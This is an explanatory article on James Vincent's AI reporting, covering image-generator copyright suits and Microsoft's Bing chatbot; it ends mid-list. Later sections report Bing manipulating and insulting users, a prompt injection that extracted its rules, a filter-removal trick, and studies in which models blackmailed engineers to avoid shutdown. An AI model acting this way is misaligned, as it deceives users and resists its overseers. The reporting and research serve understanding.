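# James Vincent's AI reporting at The Verge through 2023

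## James Vincent and his work at The Verge

James Vincent is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence and machine learning for the technology news site The Verge until December 2023. Before that he was online science and technology editor at The Independent, a British newspaper. He also wrote *Beyond Measure*, a history of measurement that was a finalist for the 2023 Los Angeles Times Book Prize. His AI coverage at The Verge included the copyright disputes over image generators, the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the 2023 warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

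Sources differ slightly on Vincent's job title and how long he held it. Roush (2023) calls him a senior reporter, and gives his time there as eight years in the headline, *Vincent departing The Verge after eight years*, but nine in the text. Vincent's author page at The Verge lists him as "Former Senior Reporter", while Science Friday, an American radio programme about science, calls him a "former senior editor". The job title on The Verge's page is probably safer to use. The Verge's feed of his articles lists nothing between 26 June 2023 and a single piece in February 2024, after he had left, so his 2023 articles all date from the first half of the year.

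The Verge has published technology news, reviews, features and investigations since 2011. Vox Media owned it during Vincent's years there. In June 2026, Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, announced it had agreed to buy the site.

### How generative models learn

Much of Vincent's later work for the site concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images or other media after learning patterns from many examples, called training data. Companies often gather this data by scraping, which means using an automated program to copy from the web in bulk. The think tank Brookings noted in *Connecting the dots* (2024) that the models behind chatbots drew on countless websites in this way.

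A model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers. The numbers start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. The training software takes an example, hides or spoils part of it, and has the model estimate what is missing. It then measures the error and nudges each number in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this on an enormous number of examples. The numbers come to capture whatever regularities help with the guessing, including those of grammar or perspective, without anyone typing in the rules.

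For a large language model, the hidden part is the next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word). The model assigns a probability *p* to every candidate, and the penalty is −log *p* for the word that came next. If the text is "the kettle is boiling" and the model, given the first three words, assigns "boiling" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the penalty drops to about 0.1. To write something new, a program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with further training on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Next-word prediction does not itself check sentences against the facts, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

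A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion learns from pictures paired with captions. Here the software adds random speckle to a picture, and the model estimates, from the spoiled picture and the caption, what speckle went in. To make a picture from a written description, the program starts with pure speckle and removes some of it at each of many steps, with the description steering every estimate. An image generator of this type therefore works on the whole picture at once, from coarse to fine, where a chatbot extends a line of text word by word. (Some newer image generators work more like language models.)

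### News reports, explainers and short posts

On 9 June 2023, in *OpenAI sued for defamation after ChatGPT fabricates legal accusations*, Vincent reported that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 5 June. In response to a journalist's request, the chatbot had made up an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a non-profit organisation.

In a news report like this one, the writer mostly relays information from documents and named people. Vincent gives the court, the filing date and the wording of OpenAI's disclaimer. He offers little legal judgment of his own, calling it unclear whether the case has substantial merit. He makes one unqualified technical claim without citing a source, that chatbots have "no reliable way to distinguish fact from fiction".

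The Verge also published much more opinionated writing than that under its "News" label. On 20 June 2023, Vincent covered a script generator from the video site Vimeo, with the phrase "corporate marketing filler" in the headline. He wrote that The Verge had not been able to try the tool and that it might turn out to be handy or trash, so the headline's negative verdict was not based on a test.

Vincent's other news reports from the same month covered a wide range of subjects. On 13 June he wrote about a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that drew 90,000 responses. Seventy per cent of respondents used AI coding tools or planned to that year, and only 3 per cent said they highly trusted them. Two days later he reported that Google had postponed launching its chatbot Bard in the European Union because Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for a privacy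 assessment and had not received it. He credited the story to Politico, which had reported it first.

In his explainer *How much electricity does AI consume?*, published on 16 February 2024, Vincent writes that nobody, apparently not even the companies that build the models, can give an exact figure. Outside researchers have little to go on because firms such as OpenAI had stopped publishing the details of how they train their models. Among the partial figures he gives is an estimate that training GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, took 1,300 megawatt-hours, about what 130 American homes use in a year. For everyday use, he cites Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, who with colleagues had run 88 models on a range of tasks, 1,000 times each. Generating text used 0.047 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 runs on average, and generating images used 2.907, roughly sixty times as much.

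One comparison in the piece goes further than its numbers support. Vincent writes that making a single image can use almost as much energy as charging a smartphone, which takes 0.012 kilowatt-hours. But the average of 2.907 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 images works out to about 0.003 per image, a quarter of a charge. Only models far above the average could come close to a full one. He does stress the word "can" and the huge spread among the ten image systems in the study, so the comparison would seriously mislead only a hasty reader.

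The Verge introduced short linked posts when it redesigned its homepage in September 2022. Nilay Patel, the editor-in-chief, regarded Twitter as the site's real competitor, according to Axios' *The Verge goes after Twitter with new redesign* (2022). The new homepage feed let selected editors and senior reporters link to good work elsewhere and add their own comments. Patel estimated that the feed would save the staff 20 hours a day, since nobody would have to write full articles about other outlets' stories. In his explanation to readers, he wrote that the site needed to "blog more", according to Roush's *The Verge unveils redesign* (2022).

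A post of this kind contains little or no reporting, and the writer can share a hunch. In early May 2023, the UK's competition regulator opened a review of large AI models. Vincent wrote in a few lines that it probably wouldn't lead to much action, because Britain had so far shied away from new AI rules. He then qualified this because the regulator had lately been "feisty". In a news report, he would normally have needed to quote someone else making that forecast.

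### The essay on the decline of the web

Vincent's *AI is killing the old web* (26 June 2023) is an opinion essay, although The Verge filed it under "Report". In it, he argues that generative AI undermines the economics of the sites it was trained on. The big platforms of the 2000s and 2010s grew by persuading huge numbers of people to fill them with text and pictures. Generative models, trained on data scraped from those platforms, produce text and pictures at almost no cost, and their output competes for attention with the people who made the originals. Vincent calls this arrangement "parasitical".

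He supports this with examples from four sites. Reddit was raising the price of automated access to its discussions, partly, its executives said, because AI firms were taking the data for free. Wikipedia's volunteers were debating whether to let language models draft articles. Stack Overflow's moderators had banned ChatGPT's answers in December 2022 because they were often wrong but looked plausible, and sorting them took too long. Management in effect reversed the ban the following May, and some moderators went on strike. Vincent considered Google the most important example because so much of the web gets its visitors from Google's search engine. Google was testing AI-written summaries placed above the links, and Avram Piltch, editor-in-chief of the site Tom's Hardware, had found that these often copied their sources word for word.

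An enthusiast on Twitter had shown off a market report on waterproof shoes written by AutoGPT, a program built on OpenAI's models. To check it, Vincent sent the report to a moderator of Reddit's hiking forum, who called it filler, said it got facts wrong and complained that it ranked brands by how prominent they were online. The example illustrates well what "subtly wrong" means, but it is thin evidence because it involves only one report and one judge. It also concerns a system from the spring of 2023, so it doesn't show how accurate models are in December 2026.

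Vincent also raises points against his own argument. He notes that Reddit was preparing to sell shares and may have used AI as an excuse for a price rise it wanted anyway. The web had already replaced printed encyclopedias, and he prefers Wikipedia to them. A large amount of junk online might even help if it led readers to pay for sources they trust and to visit them directly.

The technology newsletter Platformer quoted the piece's opening at length in *The AI is eating itself*. The piece's economic argument has held up well. In 2024, Brookings cited a forecast that traffic from search engines would fall by a quarter within two years. Axios's *AI leaves web in the lurch* (2025) predicted that most valuable new writing would end up behind paywalls or depend on less reliable support such as memberships. The Verge has made similar preparations. *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare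 for Google Zero* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the site spent two years replacing generalists with specialists in newsletters, online communities and reader data, to turn passing visitors into loyal ones. ("Google Zero" is the trade's name for the day when Google sends publishers next to no readers.) This evidence shows what publishers fear and how they are preparing, but it doesn't measure how much of the web has disappeared.

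### Humanoid robots and the Harper's article

Since leaving The Verge, Vincent has asked much the same questions about robots, including in "Kicking Robots", a 2025 cover story about humanoids for Harper's Magazine. He was already interested in robots at The Verge. In a short March 2023 post about Figure, a start-up that had announced a humanoid robot, he thought a general-purpose robot was getting closer, "however slowly", even though the company had only computer renderings to show.

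In the article, he worries about AI making mistakes in the physical world. A chatbot's error usually does limited harm, he writes in a passage that Longreads picked out in *Kicking Robots* (2025), but a robot butler that misunderstands an order could pour boiling water into a baby's cup. It would also carry cameras and microphones around the house, and hackers might exploit the remote access its makers would need to fix it. He also reports doubts from inside the industry. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told him he wasn't sure the company believed in household humanoids for the foreseeable future. His doubt carries more weight than an outsider's because Boston Dynamics builds humanoids itself.

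Vincent was blunter about the publicity when he discussed the article on the radio in Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025). He said that companies edit their videos selectively to attract investors, and that sometimes a person with a headset is steering the robot from out of view. Even a genuine backflip may mislead, because the robot may be a "blind gymnast", a phrase he borrowed from Nvidia's director of robotics for a machine that performs a routine perfectly but cannot adapt to its surroundings.

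Investors are hoping for what the industry calls a "ChatGPT moment". Language models improved sharply when developers gave them more training data and computing power, and robotics firms hope that data from homes and factories will do the same for movement. Vast amounts of text already existed, but someone has to collect records of physical work. One company, 1X, plans to put robots in homes, have people control them remotely, and use the recordings to train a model to take over. Vincent asked many engineers whether this would work. They were split, and he leaves the question open. He thinks robots will probably come to warehouses before homes, because the work is more uniform and there are no pets that a falling robot could hurt.

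In December 2025 he estimated that American companies had about a dozen humanoids working in factories, and acknowledged that the firms' secrecy made this a guess. Factories worldwide install about half a million industrial robots a year. Daily Maverick's *The unbearable weirdness of humanoid robots* (2026) put the number of humanoids in the tens of thousands by August 2026, though most were still in pilot projects, research programmes or demonstration centres. The two humanoid figures measure different things, but Vincent's clearly doesn't reflect the size of the field now. His point about usefulness has held up better. Scientific American describes humanoids that carry warehouse totes or work on assembly lines, but reports that a general household helper is still far off.

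Vincent is still impressed by the machines. At the robotics firm Apptronik he asked to kick a robot, and the staff handed him a broom handle with foam taped to the end. He shoved the robot hard in the chest. It staggered, threw its arms forward, regained its balance and walked up to him. He told Science Friday that he was awestruck. He said robots had improved enormously in the years he had been writing about them but were still years from taking anyone's job. He held the same view in May 2026, when he told Vox's podcast Today, Explained that humanoids were "nearer to flying cars" than to chatbots, where he did see "really rapid advances".

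## Stable Diffusion, artists and Getty Images v. Stability AI

Vincent's copyright reporting is mostly about the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Between September 2022 and February 2023 he covered its release, the legal questions around it and three lawsuits against Stability AI, the London company that funded its development. A group of artists filed one of the suits. Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses, filed the other two, in London and the US.

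### The release of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion became public on 22 August 2022, and Vincent profiled it the next month in *Anyone can use this AI art generator*. Until then, a few large companies had controlled the best image generators. OpenAI kept a waiting list for DALL-E and filtered its output, and Google did not let the public use Imagen. Anyone with a decent computer and a little technical knowledge could download Stable Diffusion and run it for free. It came with a filter against sexual and violent pictures, but Vincent found a Reddit post titled "How to remove the safety filter in 5 seconds".

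Much of the article is an interview with Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, who the following March signed a public call to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. Mostaque said the company had considered more filters and decided against them: "Once you start filtering something, where do you stop?" He held users responsible, saying that anyone who used the model in a way that infringed copyright was breaking the law. He also said that scraping public material from the web, even copyrighted material, was legal in both the US and the UK. Vincent attributed this view to Mostaque and warned that legal objections might still come.

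Vincent gave good evidence that the training data contained copyrighted work. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion pairs of images and captions. Independent researchers examined a sample of 12 million and found that nearly half came from 100 web domains, including Pinterest, DeviantArt and stock photo sites such as Getty's. Stable Diffusion also sometimes put a "Getty Images" watermark on its pictures, which could only have come from Getty's photographs.

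The Verge corrected the article on two points. It had originally reported that Stability AI maintained LAION-5B, when a German non-profit called LAION did, and that Stability AI alone released Stable Diffusion, when the model's licence came from a research lab at a Munich university. LAION's dataset is a list of web links and captions, so a company must download the pictures before training on them. Downloading makes copies, and the country where that copying took place later decided a large part of Getty's British case.

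Vincent wrote in the article that fears of a flood of spam from OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 had so far proved overblown. But nine months later, in his essay on the decline of the web, he described something close to that flood.

### Three copyright questions

In November 2022 Vincent published an explainer, *The scary truth about AI copyright is nobody knows what will happen next*. He asked who, if anyone, owns what a model produces, and whether people whose work went into the training data have a claim over the model or its output. The second question has two parts, whether training on copyrighted work infringes and whether a particular output infringes, because a lawfully trained model might still produce a picture that copies someone's photograph.

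American law is clearest on ownership. Vincent suggested in his explainer that a work made solely by a machine would get no copyright protection, and that substantial human input might change this. The position is still roughly the same in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress updated in November 2026. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office holds that typing a prompt does not by itself make someone an author, though it has registered hundreds of works that combine AI material with a person's own contribution. One artist is still challenging the Office's view of prompts in court.

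To prove that an output infringes, a copyright owner must show that the AI program copied their work and that the output is "substantially similar" to it. Copyright does not protect an artist's general style. This is a problem for many of the illustrators Vincent quoted or described in 2022, because much of their complaint was that Stable Diffusion could imitate living artists.

The question about training is the least settled, and in the US it depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. Judges weigh four factors:

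1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character
2. the nature of the original work
3. how much of it the user copied
4. the effect on the market for the original

Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told Vincent for the explainer that training a model on Stephen King's novels to produce a new Stephen King novel probably wouldn't be fair use, because the result would compete directly with King. American judges have since disagreed about how far that reasoning goes.

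### The artists' lawsuit

In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed a proposed class action against Stability AI, the image-generator company Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. Matthew Butterick, one of their lawyers, argued that the generators would "flood the market" with infringing images and permanently damage it for artists.

In *AI art tools Stable Diffusion and Midjourney targeted with copyright lawsuit*, Vincent disputed the artists' lawyers' claim that the models store compressed copies of training images and recombine them like a collage. He wrote that the models "do not store images at all", only mathematical representations of patterns, and create pictures from scratch.

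This correctly describes how Stable Diffusion makes an ordinary picture, because the program starts from random noise and has no library of images to cut up. But "at all" was too strong. In his report on Getty's American lawsuit the next month, Vincent mentioned new research on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce an item of its training data almost exactly.

That research was *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They reasoned that images repeated many times in the training data were the most likely to be memorised, so they selected the 350,000 most duplicated ones. They gave Stable Diffusion each image's caption 500 times, generating 175 million pictures. Each attempt starts from different random noise, so an ordinary caption should produce 500 different pictures. If at least ten were nearly identical, the researchers treated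 this as a sign of memorisation and compared them with the original.

An automatic measure of similarity confirmed 94 near-exact copies, and the researchers raised the total to 109 by inspecting the most promising images by eye. That is about three for every 10,000 images they had targeted, so Vincent's summary that this happens "in a very small number of cases" is fair. If anything, the rate overstates the risk for a typical training image, because Carlini and colleagues targeted the most duplicated images and had most success with those that appeared at least 100 times in the training data. However, the total of 109 is a minimum, because different prompts or a better search method might extract more memorised images.

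The artists' lawyers were wrong about collage in general, but they had a point about copies. Judge William Orrick, who has the case in California, dismissed most of their first complaint in October 2023 and let them rewrite it. In August 2024 he allowed the copyright claims in the new version to proceed. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes him as writing that part of the legal analysis "depends on how Stable Diffusion works". Expert witnesses will now address that technical question, which Vincent had answered in two sentences.

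### Getty goes to court

Getty announced its London case on 17 January 2023. Vincent interviewed its chief executive, Craig Peters, for *Getty Images Is Suing the Creators of AI Art Tool Stable Diffusion*. Peters said the case was not about damages or about stopping the technology. He compared it to digital music, where Napster let people share songs illegally before Spotify negotiated with labels and artists. He wanted a similar negotiation over pictures. Vincent added drily that the new arrangement would presumably have "favorable licensing terms for Getty Images".

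Getty's later conduct fits what Peters said. It had already licensed pictures to other AI developers, and in June 2026 it announced a deal with OpenAI. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes the deal as a display agreement. Permission to show pictures isn't necessarily permission to train on them, so the deal is only partial evidence that Getty is getting the market Peters wanted.

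Getty filed its US complaint in Delaware on 3 February 2023, and Vincent covered it in *Getty Images sues AI art generator Stable Diffusion in the US*. The company accused Stability AI of copying more than 12 million of its images without permission or payment to build a competing business. It also made a trademark claim. Stable Diffusion had put distorted Getty watermarks on pictures that the company called "bizarre or grotesque", such as footballers with extra fingers, and Getty argued that this damaged its name.

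Two copyright specialists told Vincent or wrote on Twitter that this complaint was better than the artists'. Andres Guadamuz, a British academic, called it "very strong" and technically more accurate, though he expected Stability AI to argue fair use and thought the case "could go either way". Aaron Moss, an American copyright lawyer, liked its focus on the copying of images for training. He thought the artists had written too much about the harm AI was doing to their occupation, whereas Getty simply objected that nobody had paid it.

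Events have partly proved them right. The artists had to rewrite their complaint, but Stability AI never asked the court to dismiss Getty's copyright claim, as Loeb & Loeb's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd* (2026) notes. A well-drafted complaint can still lose, and no court has ruled on fair use in either case.

Vincent's report has two weaknesses. He wrote that Getty's deals with other AI firms underlined "the fact that Stability AI willfully scraped its images", which presents Getty's allegation as fact before Stability AI had replied to him. He also explained transformative use by asking whether Stable Diffusion's output was different enough from its training data, which conflates the question about training with the question about outputs. A judge deciding whether training is transformative looks mainly at what the company used the copies for. The two questions overlap a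 little, because a model that often reproduced its training images would also harm the market for the originals.

### The UK judgment

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court in London on 4 November 2025. By then Getty had abandoned most of its copyright case. It dropped the claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the copying had happened in the UK, as the law firm Cripps explains in *AI training on trial*. It also dropped its claim about the pictures Stable Diffusion produced, after Stability AI blocked the prompts at issue. The ownership of AI pictures was never part of the dispute. The judge therefore answered none of the three questions set out above.

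Getty's remaining claim was secondary infringement. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy of a work. People in the UK could download Stable Diffusion, so Getty argued that Stability AI had in effect imported one, wherever the training took place. The judge agreed that something intangible, like a downloaded model, can be an article, but she ruled that this one was not an infringing copy. The numbers that make up Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, and a model is not an infringing copy just because infringing copies were used to make it. *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes her conclusion that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works.

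This is close to Vincent's own description from January 2023, that the models store patterns rather than pictures. It is harder to reconcile with the 109 images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion. But Getty did not rely on those images as evidence, and a model that can reproduce a few heavily duplicated pictures does not necessarily contain the photographs in this claim.

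The judge found that Stability AI had infringed Getty's trademarks where early versions of the model produced pictures with Getty's watermarks, but she called her findings "extremely limited in scope". She rejected the broader argument that the pictures had harmed the marks' reputation. Both companies declared victory. According to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), Getty stressed that the judge had held the model's provider, not the user, responsible for the watermarks. That ruling goes against what Mostaque had told Vincent in 2022, at least for trademarks.

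The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) suggests that, after the Getty case, companies can train their models abroad and stay out of reach of British copyright law. That conclusion may be premature, because it depends on the ruling about infringing copies, which Getty has appealed. The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026, as Pinsent Masons reports in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a company that trains a model abroad could still be liable for offering it in Britain. The court won't rule on training within the UK either way, because Getty dropped that claim.

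### The American cases in December 2026

Moss had warned Vincent that the Delaware court was backed up, and that the American case would probably take several years to get through the exchange of evidence and the main legal arguments before a trial. The case has been slow, though the backlog was only one reason. In August 2025, after two and a half years, Getty withdrew from Delaware and filed again in California, where Stability AI accepted that the court had authority over it. A trial is now scheduled for 18 January to 9 February 2028, almost five years after the first complaint, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a page that tracks the litigation. The schedule also required the two sides to try mediation by 19 October 2026, so they may settle before the trial.

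The watermark has become more important than Vincent's report suggested. He discussed it only briefly, after fair use, but five of the seven claims in the California complaint concern trademarks or unfair competition. All five survived Stability AI's motion to dismiss in April 2026. Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains why in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). On such a motion, a judge assumes that the complaint is true and decides only whether the claims are plausible, so Getty has not proved any of them.

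Stability AI's best argument was probably that Getty's trademark complaint was really a copyright complaint. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that trademark law protects whoever makes a product, not the person whose ideas or expression it contains. Thompson replied that this rule is for cases where a company sells someone else's work as its own, whereas Getty was complaining that Stability AI had released its own pictures with Getty's mark on them. She also accepted, for now, that Getty might be a "household name", as a company must be under American law to claim that someone has diluted its mark. Getty had pointed to 2.8 billion searches a year on its website and more than 708,000 customers.

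Thompson dismissed one claim, that Stability AI had supplied false copyright information through the distorted watermarks. Getty had to allege both that the company knew the information was false and that it intended the information to help or hide infringement. Getty had plausibly alleged knowledge but not intent. In its complaint, it appeared to concede that the watermarks were an accidental by-product of training, including memorisation. Thompson gave Getty until 7 May to try again.

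Vincent's expectation that the copyright claims in the American case would depend on fair use still looks sound, though no judge in that case has yet tested it. Stability AI argued fair use in October 2026 in a separate suit over about 104,000 car photographs, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Fair use was little help in predicting the London case, because Britain has no equivalent doctrine. Vincent did warn in January 2023 that the location of the organisations involved would complicate matters.

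Two rulings about books in June 2025 give the best indication of how an American judge might decide. Both came from the California court that has the artists' and Getty's cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, different judges each held that training a language model on books was fair use, although the *Bartz* judge held that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. The judges disagreed about the effect on the market. The Congressional Research Service notes that the *Kadrey* judge thought competition from AI-written books could count against fair use even if those books copied nothing, and might be decisive in another case with better evidence.

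If other judges follow him on that last point, Moss's criticism of the artists will look less fair. The harm to their occupation, which Moss thought a distraction, would become evidence on the fair use factor that the Supreme Court has called the most important. The artists would still have to prove that harm with figures on lost commissions or falling prices. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs lost largely because they had not proved such harm.

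The artists' copyright claims are going ahead against all four defendants, which now include Runway, another AI company. In September 2026 Judge Orrick postponed the hearing on fair use and other legal issues for the second time that year, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At the same hearing he will consider whether the artists can represent a wider class. He has not set a trial date, but told the parties that he did not expect to allow any more delays.

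## Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the question of sentience

In February 2023 Microsoft gave its search engine, Bing, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology and opened it to a limited group of testers. Within days they were posting screenshots of it insulting them or questioning its own existence. Vincent's two substantial pieces about it that month were a news report on the chatbot's behaviour and an opinion essay arguing that nobody should mistake it for a mind.

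### The February 2023 report

*Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) starts with conversations from Reddit, Twitter and The Verge's staff. In one, a user asked when the new Avatar film was showing. Bing answered that the film wasn't out yet, insisted that the year was 2022, and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing. It then demanded an apology. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins got a similar result when asking about a different film, which makes the original screenshots easier to believe.

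In *Bing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) published more of the Avatar conversation. Bing first gave the correct date, 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that a December 2022 release was therefore in the past, Bing changed the year and kept its claim about the film. According to Bing's leaked instructions, the model's own knowledge stopped in 2021, before the film came out, which probably explains the original mistake.

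Those instructions leaked partly through Kevin Liu, a Stanford student. Liu got Bing to print them with a prompt injection, a message that gets a chatbot to disregard its developer's rules. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that they were genuine. In later conversations with other people, Bing described Liu as someone who had "harmed me". When users explained that such tests could improve its security, it accused them of lying. Bing could have found news of Liu's discovery by searching the web, so it didn't need any memory of Liu to produce these replies.

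Bing told a member of The Verge's staff that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams, seen them flirting and complaining about their bosses, and manipulated them. Vincent treated this as disinformation, and the leaked rules limited the chatbot's actions to the chat box.

Vincent warned that nobody could confirm all of these conversations, because chatbots give different answers to the same question and Microsoft kept changing Bing. He thought many were real because there were so many reports, some from experts he trusted, and because of screen recordings and his colleagues' own chats. This is a sensible way to handle screenshots from strangers. The headline is less careful because it calls Bing a liar, which implies that Bing knew the truth and meant to deceive, and nothing in the report shows either.

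Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, replied that Bing was an early preview and might give unexpected or inaccurate answers for reasons such as the length or context of a conversation.

Vincent wrote that Microsoft needed to avoid "another Tay", referring to the chatbot he had covered in *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Users got Tay to post racist and sexist remarks within 24 hours of its release on Twitter. Vincent went through its tweets and found that many of the worst were users' own words, which Tay would repeat on request, but that Tay had generated a few itself. The comparison with Bing is only partly apt, because no user dictated Bing's webcam story.

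Bing later also called Vincent "biased and unfair" for writing about its mistakes, as his colleague Adi Robertson reported in *AI search engines are not your friends*. Robertson found Bing's outbursts funny but thought them bad product design. A search engine that attacks its critics is promoting its owner's interests, and readers can't rely on it to find criticism of itself.

### Long chats and missing training

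Microsoft explained the chatbot's behaviour more fully on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*. It said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. The company thought most people would never see this.

Tom Warren covered the post for The Verge in *Microsoft says talking to Bing for too long*, adding that the site's staff had received hostile answers after only a couple of prompts about articles on Bing. In an Associated Press report, carried by Arab News as *Is Bing too belligerent?* (2023), Bing similarly became defensive after a handful of questions about its past errors and eventually compared the reporter to Hitler. Chat length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but within days Microsoft capped chats at five questions per session and 50 per day, as Warren reported in *Microsoft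 limits Bing chat to five replies*.

Another explanation is that Microsoft prepared the model differently from ChatGPT, which rarely insulted anyone. Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped the training on people's ratings that ChatGPT went through and relied on written instructions instead. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued the same at greater length in the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, and later added that the guess had been confirmed. Gwern also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the chatbot out without more training.

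Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the Bing chatbot, and people later used it for the chatbot's erratic persona. Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, said in tweets quoted by Gwern that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". This looks doubtful, because Gwern's *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* lists a 2022 complaint titled "This AI Chatbot 'Sidney' Is Misbehaving".

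Vincent's report doesn't discuss the missing training, and I think that is its main gap.

ChatGPT had presumably learned from much the same web text as Bing, so something else must explain why only Bing behaved like this.

### Stories about rogue AI

Vincent's explanation is that chatbots are trained on web text that includes science fiction about rogue AI and "moody teenage blog posts", and that they follow users' cues, so when someone steers the conversation towards a machine with secret desires, the chatbot continues that story.

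The second part of Vincent's explanation, which he limited to conversations that users had steered, fits some of them well. Kevin Roose of The New York Times, whose two-hour chat became the most famous, asked Bing about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress. He encouraged it to be "as unfiltered as possible", and it answered that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Steering does not explain why Bing kept contradicting the user who asked for Avatar showings, because that user gave no such cue.

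The first part was a conjecture in 2023, and researchers have since tested it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then described situations to each version and offered it two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers wanted. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The added stories covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

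| Training text about AI | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports Vincent, because the model behaved better when it had read little about AI. The third row supports him less strongly. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so a rise from 45 to 51 might reflect confusion as much as imitation, and the score on the second set did not rise. The good stories had by far the largest effect. After further training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, the version with added bad stories did better than the one trained on ordinary web text.

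The effect may not carry over to larger models. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers describe giving some of the same stories to a model similar to the company's o4-mini, then training it to reason. The good stories still helped and the bad ones still hurt on questions like those in the table. In more realistic tests, such as whether a model cheats on an impossible coding task, the stories made no significant difference on average.

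Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that later training easily outweighs what a model has read. They trained a model on documents about dispatchers who choose ships according to a charter of rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. If Bing worked in a similar way, the training it lacked probably affected its behaviour more than the text it had read.

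Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has taken a view close to Vincent's. In fictional test scenarios, some of its models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). As evidence, its *Teaching Claude why* reports that one model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent after training on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. This shows that the new material helped, but not that the old stories had caused the blackmail. The researchers wrote only that the model "most likely" learned it from science fiction, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

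Models can also become misaligned without being trained on new stories about AI. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers on unrelated topics about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. Its earlier training data presumably included plenty of science fiction, so old stories may have shaped the content of these answers even though training on the code triggered them. On this evidence, Vincent's explanation for Bing is still plausible as one cause among several.

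Gwern pointed out that every article and screenshot about Sydney would end up in the training data of later models, which could then imitate the chatbot. Those articles include Vincent's.

### The mirror test essay

In psychology, the mirror test checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection or takes it for another animal. Vincent's essay *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing* applies the idea to chatbots. The reflection is human writing, and people who see a new form of life in it have failed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

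1. Chatbots are "autocomplete tools". They analyse a huge amount of human writing, including stories about superintelligent machines, and try to recreate it.
2. Mimicking speech doesn't make a computer sentient, that is, able to have experiences or feelings.
3. People are quick to see minds in programs that talk.
4. Chatbots are therefore software and not sentient, and writers who hint at something more are encouraging a dangerous illusion.

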